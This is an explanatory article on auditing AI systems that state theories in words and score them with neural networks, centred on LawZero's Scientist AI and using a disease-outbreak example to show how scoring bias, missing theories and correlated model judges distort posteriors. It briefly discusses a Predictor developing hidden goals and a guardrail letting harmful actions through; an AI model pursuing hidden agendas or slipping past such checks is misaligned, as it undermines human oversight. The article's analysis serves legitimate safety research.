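# Auditing AI systems that state theories in words but score them with neural networks

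## Theories in words and the neural network that judges them

Some proposed AI systems would explain data roughly as a scientist does. They would write candidate theories in ordinary language or mathematics, estimate how probable each theory is given the evidence, and answer questions by combining the theories the evidence supports. One such proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, and is still building the system.

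In a system of this kind, people could read the theories but not the neural network that weighs them against the evidence, because the network consists of a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Anyone who wants to check a conclusion therefore has to work out whether the written theories support the probability the network produces. LawZero wants the Scientist AI to help with research and also to serve as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. A badly wrong estimate could let a dangerous action through.

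### An outbreak with two explanations

Suppose that several dozen people in a town fall ill with stomach cramps in the same week. A *theory*, or hypothesis, is one or more statements, in words or logic, that someone offers to explain the data. One theory here is that a contaminated water supply caused the outbreak, and a competing theory is that contaminated food from the market did. The data are three case notes that doctors typed in free text. The first describes a man who drinks tap water all day and seldom goes to the market. The second describes a family in which the only member to stay well drinks bottled water. The third describes a woman who fell ill the evening after she ate shellfish from a market stall.

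The *prior* of a theory is its probability before anyone takes the data into account. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a theory a lower prior the more bits it takes to express in some chosen language. Each additional bit halves the prior, so ten more bits divide it by 1,024. The two outbreak theories are about equally short, so each can start with a prior of one half.

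The *likelihood*, written P(D|H), is the probability of the data D if a given theory H is true. For a comparison of two theories only the ratio of their likelihoods matters. Say that the first note is twice as probable if the water is to blame as it is if the food is, and that the ratio for the second note is 1.5. For the third it is 0.8, which counts slightly in favour of the food. Provided that the notes are independent of one another once the cause is fixed, the ratios multiply:

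2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

The odds began even, so they are now 2.4 to 1 for the water, which is a probability of 2.4 / (2.4 + 1), or about 0.71. This is the *posterior*, the probability of a theory given the data. In general, P(H|D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D|H). This rule was already the core of Bengio's earlier sketch of the system in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

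People often want to know the cause so that they can predict something else. A health officer might ask whether a household that uses town water and never shops at the market will have a case next week. Suppose the probability is 0.30 if the water theory is true and 0.05 if the food theory is. The *posterior predictive* is the average of the two predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior: 0.71 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 0.23. Bengio and colleagues regard this averaging as a safety advantage. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that settled on a single theory would be unjustifiably confident, while averaging gives an intermediate probability of harm.

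So far the likelihoods have simply been given, and in practice they are the hard part. The water theory leaves a great deal open, such as which main carried the contamination, when it began, how much each patient drank and whether the patient remembered correctly. The probability of a note under that theory is a sum over all the possibilities, each weighted by its own probability. Summing over everything a question leaves unstated is called *marginalisation*. With one unstated fact it is easy. Imagine that the notes omit addresses, that half the town's streets lie on the contaminated main, and that a note like the first has probability 0.07 for a patient on that main and 0.01 for a patient elsewhere. Then

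P(first note | water) = 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.04

If the same note has probability 0.02 under the food theory, the ratio is 2, as above. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of terms, so thirty of them give more than a billion terms.

*Amortised inference* is a way to avoid this computation. Engineers train a neural network once to give approximate answers to probability questions, and it then answers each new question quickly, without a fresh calculation. Bengio and colleagues warn that older methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possibilities by a long random walk, can be very slow and inaccurate. The drawback of amortised inference is that the step from the note to the number happens inside a network. For free text, it is hard to see an alternative, because no textbook formula turns "drinks tap water all day" into a likelihood.

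### What an audit has to establish

In an *audit*, an outsider uses available records and tests to check whether the stated grounds support a conclusion. In the outbreak, the conclusion is the 0.71, or the 0.23 for the household, and the grounds are the theories and the case notes.

The health officer can easily understand what "the water supply caused the outbreak" asserts, what evidence would count against it, and what to do if it is true. But the officer can't tell from that sentence whether the first note deserves a ratio of 2, because the sentence would be the same if the network had returned 1.1 or 10. To check the theory's score, the officer needs other information, perhaps records of earlier outbreaks or an estimate by another method.

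The conclusion can be wrong even if every score is right. Bengio sorted the errors of such networks into missing hypotheses, spurious hypotheses, and inaccurate probabilities for the right hypotheses. He thought missing hypotheses were by far the most dangerous, partly because they are hard to notice, since a network that gives a good theory almost no probability will hardly ever sample it. If the illness in fact passes from person to person, both outbreak theories are false, and 0.71 was calculated correctly from a list that omits the true theory. The officer would also want to know that the figure on the screen follows from the theories and their scores. With two theories and three notes, the officer can check this with a pocket calculator, unless a network also produces the final answer.

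LawZero uses "auditable" more loosely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply it to the ordinary program code around the network and to explanations in words, where they expect any hidden aims of the system to show up. A person can read both, but an audit in the fuller sense also requires checking the scores.

### The Scientist AI in 2025 and in 2026

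The design of February 2025 has two parts. A *world model* generates theories to explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Both theories and questions consist of statements in natural or formal language, and the theories are causal models, which link each statement to its direct causes. Bengio and colleagues insisted on statements because a language model assigns probabilities to words, and a true claim may be an improbable string of words. With statements, multiplying the probability of each step in an argument, given the steps before it, gives the probability of the whole chain.

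The world model and the inference machine would both use neural networks, and the inference machine could learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. According to the paper, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised domains with short theories, and nobody had yet shown that the methods would scale.

By July 2026 the parts had new names and a somewhat different arrangement. The *Predictor* takes a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that it is true. An example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. The *Explainer* proposes other statements that may bear on the question, and the Predictor assigns the probabilities to those as well. For the outbreak, the Explainer might propose "a main burst on Sunday" and the Predictor might put that at 0.4. (In more general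 terms the Explainer is the proposer of theories and the Predictor is their scorer; Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, speak of a generator and an estimator and compare them to a prover and a verifier.)

The Predictor can answer directly in one quick pass, or the system can draw several small sets of the Explainer's statements, have the Predictor evaluate each set, and average the results. With the second method, the user can receive the statements along with the number, as an explanation trace. Although the trace consists of the Explainer's statements, the Explainer is not the source of the system's judgments. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

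The 2026 design also changes the data by marking every record as one of two kinds, a step called *contextualisation*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records only that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. All three case notes would be communication acts. One would record that a doctor wrote on Tuesday that the patient drinks tap water all day. A laboratory's count of bacteria in a water sample could be a factual observation.

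Whether the patient really drinks tap water all day becomes a *latent variable*, something nobody has observed and whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. The design requires the Explainer to include it among its proposals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. However many people say so, a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does, given everything else on record about the planet. This helps an auditor because a trace can show separately how far the system relied on a patient's word. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it.

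### Readable theories and unreadable intuition

In both versions of the design, a network produces the numbers that determine how much weight the words get. Its role extends beyond answering users' questions. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that the inference machine may also have to estimate the likelihoods that determine the posterior over theories, because a theory and the data each mention only some aspects of the world and marginalising exactly over the rest is infeasible. The same network could then help decide how much the water theory counts and later use that theory to make predictions. An outsider who reads the theory and sees the figure 0.71 may be unable to tell why the first note counted double.

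Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the networks are "always going to make mistakes", and he wants the system to estimate how reliable each answer is and to reject questions where that estimate is low. This would help, but somebody would have to check those estimates too. LawZero's formal safety argument does not cover errors such as giving a likelihood ratio of 2 when it should be 1.1. The argument concerns the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, expressly excludes one-off honest mistakes.

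Proponents argue for readable theories by comparing them with human science. Scientific theories use language that people can understand, and they explain a great deal of data. Bengio and colleagues point out that these theories mostly do so with the help of inference tools, such as simulators and approximate algorithms. A causal law predicts an effect when all of its causes are given, but people rarely ask questions in that form. The health officer knows that a household uses town water but little else about it. A prediction then requires averaging over the unknown causes and over rival accounts of what causes what, and Bengio and colleagues use the neural network to do this.

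They also expect people to be able to understand the theories themselves. The prior favours short theories, and limited computing power favours theories that need little computation to make predictions. Together these tend to produce compact causal mechanisms of the kind scientists write down, though the authors do not present this as a guarantee. Where no compact theory exists, the generator could, as a last resort, write the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor into the theory, making part of the theory itself unreadable. Bengio had likewise allowed that the concepts in a theory might be interpretable even if the relationships between them could not always be put compactly into words.

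According to the 2025 paper, a user could ask the system about its leading explanations, but the intuitive and often more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". The paper makes the same point about most questions people ask human experts. Its example is a physicist who knows the causal mechanism behind the motion of particles in flowing water. In daily life, the physicist's brain makes fast, useful approximations of how water will behave, which the physicist may be unable to explain.

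The comparison is fair for how a theory is used, but weaker for why anyone should accept the theory. People accept the equations of fluid flow because others could repeat the calculations and experiments behind them, not because physicists have good intuitions about water. In the Scientist AI, unreadable judgment may also enter into the choice of theory. Human science involves some of this too. An epidemiologist who reads the three case notes and suspects the water could hardly say why the first note is worth 2 rather than 1.5. But her colleagues can read the same notes and disagree with her, and they can check how often she was right in earlier outbreaks. The analogy therefore supports putting the network through comparable tests.

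Bengio and colleagues also reply that a person, or another AI, should be able to demand a justification for any part of an explanation, and then a justification for that, much as scientists do when they review one another's work. In the outbreak example, suppose the officer asks why the first note has a ratio of 2. The system returns the breakdown from earlier: half the streets on the contaminated main, 0.07 for patients there, 0.01 for patients elsewhere, and 0.02 under the food theory. The officer checks the waterworks map and finds that the main serves only a fifth of the streets. The likelihood under the water theory becomes 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.022, the ratio drops to 1.1, and the posterior for the water theory falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

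The officer would have found a real error that reading the theory alone would never have exposed, because a public record happened to exist for one of the numbers. The officer can't check the 0.07 against a map. If the officer asks about it, the system can offer more statements with more probabilities, but those also come from the network. The network also may not have used this breakdown to arrive at 2, although Fornasiere and colleagues maintain that predictions must flow through an interpretable structure.

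The designers place some limits on what the system may offer as an explanation. In the 2025 plan, its statements must be jointly probable and should reduce the uncertainty of the quick answer. Bengio and colleagues say that under the 2026 training scheme, a plausible rationale that fails to support its conclusion would make the stated probabilities inconsistent and incur a penalty. But they acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs in a non-verbal form that the Explainer cannot express. If a phrase in the first note moved the ratio to 2 in a way that no sentence captures, the officer could keep asking and never learn about it.

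## What the network decides at each step

To answer the health officer's question about the household, a system that reasons with written theories has to propose theories, interpret their wording, score each one against each item of data, turn the scores into weights, and average the theories' predictions.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What engineers can log | What may stay inside a network |
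|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The case notes, the question, earlier theories | Sentences | The prompt and every candidate, including rejected ones | Why these theories and no others |
| Interpreting | One sentence | Something definite enough to make predictions | The program, if there is one | The meaning the network gives to the words |
| Scoring | One theory and one item of data | A likelihood | One number for each pair | How the network reached the number |
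| Weighting | Priors and likelihoods | Posterior weights | The whole calculation | Nothing, if a short program does it |
| Averaging | Weights and each theory's prediction | The answer | Every prediction | How the network derived each prediction |

The network's interpretation of a theory's wording is easy to overlook. "The water supply caused the outbreak" may or may not cover shellfish that a stallholder rinsed under the tap. The illness of the woman who ate at the market stall counts against the theory if such shellfish are excluded, but hardly does if they are included. The theory's likelihood therefore depends on how the network interprets the sentence, even though the wording stays the same.

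Existing and proposed systems fall into four groups, by how much of this work is hidden inside a network. A *program-scored* system turns each theory into code and scores it with an explicit formula. In a *prediction-scored* system, a language model makes predictions under the theory and a formula compares them with the data. A *network-scored* system, such as the Scientist AI, uses a network to output the probability directly. A *theory-free* system answers without stating any theory.

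### Theories that run as code

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a program-scored system built to model how people learn concepts from examples. Each theory pairs a short English description with a Python program that implements it. For "multiples of three", the program would take a number and return yes or no. As in the outbreak case, the system multiplies a theory's prior by the likelihood it gives each example.

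In the simplest version, θ is the chance that an example has the wrong label. An example has likelihood 1 − θ if the program's output matches its label and θ if not, apart from a constant shared by all theories. The researchers set θ to 0.01 and later fitted it to human data. At 0.01, one mismatch divides a theory's odds by 0.99/0.01, or 99.

The prior depends on a theory's length. For number concepts, it is proportional to e raised to minus the word count, so five extra words divide the prior by about 148, a larger penalty than for getting an example wrong. Auditors can find this rule and dispute it if they think the penalty is far too steep.

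The system cannot consider every possible theory, so it keeps a small pool and revises the pool as data arrive. This is a form of *sequential Monte Carlo*, and the theories in the pool are its *particles*. With each new example, the system goes through four steps:

1. A language model, mainly GPT-4 in the experiments, reads the examples so far and the current pool, and writes some new theories.
2. The system puts old and new theories on one list and draws a new pool from it.
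3. It runs the programs on the examples and weights each theory.
4. It resamples, so that theories with low weights tend to drop out and theories with high weights appear several times.

The weight in step 3 comes from an earlier version of the method, which Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) set out in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*. For a new theory h′ it is

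w′ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ γ′(h′) r(hᵢ | h′) / γ(hᵢ) ] / q(h′)

The sum runs over the n theories hᵢ of the old pool and their weights wᵢ. γ is a theory's prior times its likelihood before the new example, and γ′ is the same product afterwards. q is the probability of proposing h′, and r is the probability of a reverse step from h′ to an old theory. The 2024 method makes r uniform, and the 2026 system makes q the same for everything on the list, so both cancel when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, leaving γ′(h′), the prior times the likelihood.

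This lets an auditor recompute every weight without access to GPT-4's internal probabilities. But the calculation takes GPT-4's list of theories as given, so it doesn't show why GPT-4 included one theory and left out another.

The auditor also has to check that the program has the same meaning as the sentence. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rules and a weaker model, GPT-3.5, translated them into code. One rule was "the majority of blocks is red". In a scene with two red blocks, one blue and one green, this is true if "majority" means the most common colour, but false if it means more than half. The translator has to pick one meaning, and the auditor can see which by reading the program.

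The experiments used Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks. After seven experiments of their own, players judge whether eight new scenes fit the rule. People averaged 5.26 correct, a language model playing alone 4.60, and the full system 6.55. Another version treats every rule as fuzzy: a scene that fits the rule has probability δ of a positive result, and a scene that does not fit has probability 1 − ε, where δ and ε are unknown and lie between 0.5 and 1. With this noise assumption, which takes up one line of the formula, the system scored only 5.35 but predicted people's individual judgments far better than the version with strict rules.

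In 2026 the researchers added 250 tasks in which people learn a procedure for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals per example, the system tracked how hard people found the tasks more closely than a purpose-built search that tried up to 500,000 programs. This is impressive evidence about human learning and about how much work a good proposer saves, but it is weaker evidence that the highest-weighted theories are true, because the system also had to match people's mistakes.

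All this depends on data that a program can check. The same paper includes a shopping assistant that asks customers questions and updates its beliefs about which product they want. A Python program generally can't decide whether a customer's reply fits a given shampoo, so for this task the likelihood "simply queries a language model". The weighting is still exact, but the scores are as opaque as those for the three case notes.

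### Predictions scored by a formula

Even when nobody can easily turn a theory into a program, a language model can often read the theory and predict something from it. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, built a prediction-scored system this way with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. One of its tasks is to label sequences of four integers, and a typical theory is that the label is 1 if the integers have an even sum. The model reads the theory and a sequence and predicts a label. A formula outside the model then compares the predictions with the true labels:

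log P(data | theory) = (number right) × log(1 − ε) + (number wrong) × log ε

with ε = 0.05. For numerical predictions ŷ of true values y, the formula is

log P(data | theory) = −(1/2τ) Σ (y − ŷ)²

with τ = 1. One extra wrong label divides a theory's odds by 19, compared with 99 for a mismatch in the program-scored system. If one theory gets two more examples right than another, its odds improve by a factor of 361 under the first noise setting and 9,801 under the second. People choose these constants, so an auditor should vary them and see whether the conclusion survives.

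Zhang and colleagues tested two algorithms, each with a pool of ten theories. VPP-MH adapts the Metropolis–Hastings method, which wanders through the possibilities by proposing changes and accepting only some of them. The language model sees a theory's predictions on ten examples and writes a revision, which the system accepts with probability

min(1, P(batch | revision) / P(batch | old theory))

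A revision that makes one more mistake thus has a 1 in 19 chance of acceptance. The standard rule also includes the ratio of the two priors and the ratio of the proposal probabilities. The researchers left both out because they had no practical way to compute the probability that a language model writes a given paragraph. They acknowledge that the algorithm therefore targets only an approximation of the posterior. At the end, all ten theories count equally.

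VPP-SMC weights each theory in proportion to exp(log P(recent data | theory) / β), where the recent data are the last 40 examples and β falls from 10 to 1 during training. Early on, a theory with one more mistake than its rival has 74% as much weight, and by the end it has 5%. If a few theories come to hold most of the weight, the system resamples. The language model then revises every theory, making small changes to the better half and larger changes to the rest. The final answer is a weighted average of predictions or a weighted vote.

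On the even-sum task, VPP-SMC labelled every test sequence correctly in all three trials, while VPP-MH averaged 90.6% and an older method that keeps a single theory averaged 87.2%. When the researchers ran the older method five times on each dataset, at least one run always found the correct rule. Yet an unweighted vote among the five was right only 67.2% of the time, because wrong rules outvoted the correct one. On fitting a quadratic curve, the mean squared error fell from 74.8 with a single theory to 3.1 with VPP-SMC. The tasks were small and artificial, with 100 training examples each, and both algorithms took about fifteen times as long as a single run of the older method.

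Readable theories helped with diagnosis here. On a task where the true rule was whether the sequence contained a zero, one run of the older method scored 36.7%. Its theory was about "exactly two identical integers that are not adjacent", so anyone who knew the true rule could see what had gone wrong.

If engineers log the model's predictions, an auditor can recompute every score, weight and vote. Each wording of a theory gets its own weight, so someone has to add up the weights of theories that mean the same thing. On the even-sum task, the top theory had a weight of only 0.111, even though all ten theories stated the same correct rule. The weights also leave out the prior, so theories aren't penalized for length. In the published pseudocode, the language model revises the theories once more after the last weighting, so the final answer combines the new texts with weights calculated for the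 old ones.

An auditor can't see how Llama gets from a theory to a prediction, but for the even-sum rule they can add up four integers and check whether the model applied the rule correctly. Errors in applying a theory matter because the formula scores the theory and the model's use of it together. Suppose a theory gives the right equation for a curve, but the model makes an arithmetic error and misses one point by 2. The log-likelihood drops by 2²/2 = 2, which divides the theory's odds by about 7.4 even though the equation is right. Zhang and colleagues consider their method better suited to finding rules than to precise numerical prediction, partly because the model is weak at arithmetic.

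### Probabilities straight from a network

These formulas cannot be applied to free-text case notes, which contain nothing for them to compare. In the network-scored Scientist AI, the Predictor instead estimates how probable such a note is.

Take the statement "a main burst on Sunday", which the Predictor put at 0.4. Suppose it puts the chance of a case in the household at 0.35 if the main burst and 0.15 if it did not. The answer is

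0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.23

When there are many statements, the system samples their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities, gets the answer under each sample, and averages the answers. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer can also propose a structure for the statements, such as a chain. This structure determines how to break their joint probability into simpler pieces.

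If engineers logged the statements, the structure, the random draws and every probability, the auditor could redo the sum. Because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, the auditor could also ask it the same question months later and compare the results, though neither check would explain why the burst main got a probability of 0.4.

Two of the five steps are hardly visible in this design, which has no program to show how the network has interpreted a statement. Bengio and colleagues ask that the Predictor never confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it, so that any ambiguity in the wording shows up as uncertainty. This precaution is sensible, but it means a probability of 0.5 could reflect doubt about the facts or about what the sentence means.

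Scoring may also never happen as a separate step. The Predictor learns to approximate the posterior given its whole training dataset, so its answers already reflect that evidence. If the case notes were in the dataset, there may be no stored figure for the first note's contribution. If the officer instead supplies the notes with the question, an auditor can ask again without the first note and see how much the answer changes. This would show the officer how much the note affected the answer, but not why it had that effect.

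A perfectly coherent Predictor would give the same average answer whichever statements were chosen, but current language models do not. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found average gaps of 0.08 to 0.37 in log-odds between seven models' direct answers and their own averages.

The Predictor can also skip the statements and return 0.23 directly, which makes the system theory-free for that query, as any chatbot is when it gives only an answer. An auditor then has only the questions and answers, and can at most look for a theory that would have produced similar answers. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) did this with o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. They showed it 255 sets of example numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and for each set asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept.

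The researchers then compared the answers with several explicit models of reasoning, using a divergence measure that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1. People's answers came closest to a full Bayesian model that averages over many concepts, with a divergence of 0.30. o1-mini's answers came closest to a model that ignores priors and uses only the concept with the highest likelihood, with a divergence of 0.42. So o1-mini behaved somewhat as if it settled on a single explanation. But 0.42 is not a close match, and even a closer match would not show that the network worked that way.

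### When the scorer also selects the theories

The 2025 design of the Scientist AI may use its inference machine both to estimate likelihoods and to answer questions, and the designers point out that this would bias the choice of theories. Theories that take a lot of computing to apply are often detailed and give high probability to only a few possible observations. A network with limited resources will often fail to work out which observations those are. It then gives the actual data too low a likelihood, and the theory loses posterior weight.

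A version of the water theory might trace the contamination to one particular valve. A hydraulic calculation would show that the valve feeds 30 of the town's 120 streets. If these are equally affected, the theory gives a patient's street a probability of 1/30. A network that cannot do the calculation spreads its probability over all 120 streets and returns 1/120. With five independent patients, all on affected streets, the likelihood is too low by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, which has the same effect as ten extra bits of length in the prior. This network would give the same likelihood to a vaguer theory, that the water is contaminated somewhere, and the vaguer theory would score higher overall because it is shorter.

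The designers consider this bias mostly reasonable. They point out that the equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but nobody can solve them exactly at that scale, so chemists use rougher theories that they can compute with. A system with limited resources should likewise prefer chemistry for such questions. The designers also expect the bias to help with safety, because a theory that includes a hidden agent with elaborate plans would take a lot of computation and so receive less weight.

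That is a fair defence for someone who wants predictions from this network, but an auditor who wants to know what caused the outbreak has more reason to worry. A low posterior for the valve theory might mean that the evidence contradicts it or that the network cannot compute what the theory predicts, and the auditor cannot tell which from the number alone.

The problem could also reinforce itself, because the inference machine would learn largely from the world model's synthetic examples. Few of those examples would come from a theory with an unfairly low posterior, so the network would get little practice with that theory and might keep underestimating it. The training methods the designers have in mind allow extra practice where the network's approximation is poor, which would counteract the loop if the training procedure can find those places.

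The 2026 Predictor similarly both judges the Explainer's statements and uses them to answer questions. The prediction-scored system has a milder form of the problem, as the arithmetic slips showed, but there an auditor can work out what the theory implies and compare that with the network's output. For the valve theory, an engineer with a map of the pipes could do the hydraulic calculation independently and replace 1/120 with 1/30. An auditor cannot do this for every theory, so it would make most sense for detailed theories that experts take seriously and the network rates poorly.

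### Theories that nobody proposed

Weights that sum to 1 over a finite list leave nothing for theories that are not on it. Suppose that with every plausible theory included, the posteriors would be 0.40 for the water, 0.35 for an infection that passes from person to person, and 0.25 for the market food. If the proposer never writes down the person-to-person theory, the other two take over its share:

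0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 and 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38

The water is still 1.6 times as probable as the food, and every likelihood an auditor checks is still correct. In general, if the missing theories should have a total posterior of m, the weight on every listed theory is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − m).

The damage to a prediction depends on how far the missing theory disagrees with the rest. Say a hospital wants to know whether a nurse who treats the patients will fall ill, and takes precautions if the probability is above 0.05. Let the probability be 0.02 if the water is to blame, 0.60 if the illness is infectious and 0.04 if the food is to blame. With all three theories the answer is

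0.40 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.23

With only two theories, the weighted average prediction is 0.62 × 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.04, or about 0.03, and the hospital does nothing. The error is the missing theory's weight, m, times the gap between its prediction and the average of the others, here 0.35 × 0.57, or 0.20. A guardrail that averages over a list of theories could also let a harmful action through if a theory is missing from the list.

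The number experiments by Piriyakulkij and colleagues show how the theories in the pool can affect a conclusion. Given the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order, people tend to settle on a concept like "numbers around 30". If 31 comes second to last, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. The program-scored system reproduced this pattern. An exact posterior could not, because it multiplies the same likelihoods in either order. The early examples influence which theories are in the pool, and later examples can't raise the weight of a theory that has dropped out unless the language model proposes it again. The researchers wanted this effect because people show it too, but an auditor who recomputed the final weights could find them correct for both orders.

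Agreement within the pool is no safeguard either. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by how often their ten theories disagree. On the tasks that VPP-SMC solved perfectly, the theories agreed on every test example, but ten theories that all lacked the same idea could also agree on every example.

The Scientist AI proposal includes giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least does not overlook an explanation people have already thought of. That would probably be enough for the outbreak, because person-to-person infection is already in textbooks, but it would not help with an explanation nobody has thought of yet.

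Engineers can also log the likelihoods before the system scales the weights to sum to 1. If the best program in a pool mislabels a third of the examples, the pool is probably missing a better one, even if that program's weight is 0.99. Engineers cannot count mismatches this way when the evidence is free-text case notes. The officer can see that the first note had a probability of 0.04 under the water theory and 0.02 under the food theory, but cannot tell from those figures whether a third theory would have given it a probability of 0.4.

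## How scoring errors build up across the evidence

Even with a complete list of theories, the conclusion depends on the scores, and small errors in the scores add up. Taking natural logarithms turns the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratios into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(noteᵢ | water) / P(noteᵢ | food) ]

This sum is in *nats*, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The three notes in the outbreak example contribute 0.69, 0.41 and −0.22 nats. The total is 0.88 nats, which corresponds to odds of 2.4 to 1.

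If the network scores every note d nats too high in favour of the water theory, then after n notes the log odds are too high by nd, and the odds are too high by a factor of exp(nd). With d = 0.05 and 100 notes, that factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the notes favoured neither theory, the system would give the water theory a probability of 0.993. No epidemiologist could detect this error by reading a single note, because 0.05 nats only changes a likelihood ratio of 1.00 to 1.05.

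Stating theories in readable sentences does not limit how far scoring errors can move the posterior. Over n notes, an average bias of (ln F)/n per note is enough to multiply the odds by F. For a factor of 148 over 1,000 notes, that is 0.005 nats per note, or an error of about half a percent in each likelihood ratio. Two networks could score the same theories on the same notes, differ imperceptibly on each note, and reach opposite conclusions. An auditor therefore needs a limit on the scoring errors, which the wording of the theories cannot supply.

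### Bias, noise and shared errors

Errors do less harm when they are independent and average zero, because they partly cancel. If each score's error has standard deviation s, the total error over n notes has standard deviation s√n. If s is 0.5, ten times the bias above, the noise typically adds up to 5 nats over 100 notes, the same as the bias. Over 10,000 notes, the noise typically adds up to 50 nats, while the bias adds up to 500.

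Real evidence also grows in proportion to n. If the average note favours the true theory by 0.2 nats, 10,000 notes provide 2,000 nats and the noise hardly matters. But the bias is still a quarter of the size of the evidence, no matter how many notes there are. If the average note favours the food by only 0.03 nats, a bias of 0.05 nats towards the water outweighs it, so more data makes the system more certain of the wrong theory.

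Independent errors are a doubtful assumption when one network scores every note. A network that overrates the phrase "tap water" will overrate it wherever it appears. If the errors on any two notes have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

s √( n [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

For large n, the typical total error approaches ns√ρ, so it grows in proportion to n, as a bias does. With 100 notes, s = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1, it is 16.5 nats, compared with 5 nats if the errors were independent.

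Having several models score each note cancels errors only if the models make different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for language models that choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

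Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. At the measured correlation, an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones. None of these judges was estimating likelihoods, and the correlations may differ for that task, but agreement among models is clearly a poor substitute for a trusted reference.

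### Notes that repeat one another

Adding up log ratios also assumes that the notes are independent once the cause is fixed. Three neighbours may all have blamed the tap water because they heard the same rumour. The total can then be too high even if each note's score is correct on its own.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied this with artificial cases that have an exact answer. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, which issue three reports each. Any single report is right with probability 0.65, so it is worth ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 nats. If three reports from one source agree, their combined value depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

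| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 |

If the three reports have a correlation of 0.3, a system that adds them all up counts 1.3 reports too many, or 0.8 nats. Ten sources with the same error, all pointing the same way, would inflate the odds by a factor of about 3,000.

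A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This is right for exact copies but discards evidence in every other row of the table. When the three reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the exact answer rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases and came 0.014 closer to the exact answer. An auditor who checked only compliance would have ranked GPT-6 Luna below the other two models, although it was the only one of the three whose answers became more accurate.

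*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same remedy into a forecasting system. A language model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and chooses labels for how strongly it supports each outcome. The system groups items by source and keeps one from each group, then uses a formula to turn the labels into likelihoods and combine them. On most measures, LEAP forecasts better than the same model does when it reads all the evidence at once. LEAP also reports how much leaving out each item changes the forecast. This would expose one wildly wrong score but not a bias of 0.05 nats in each of 100 notes, because no single note has much effect.

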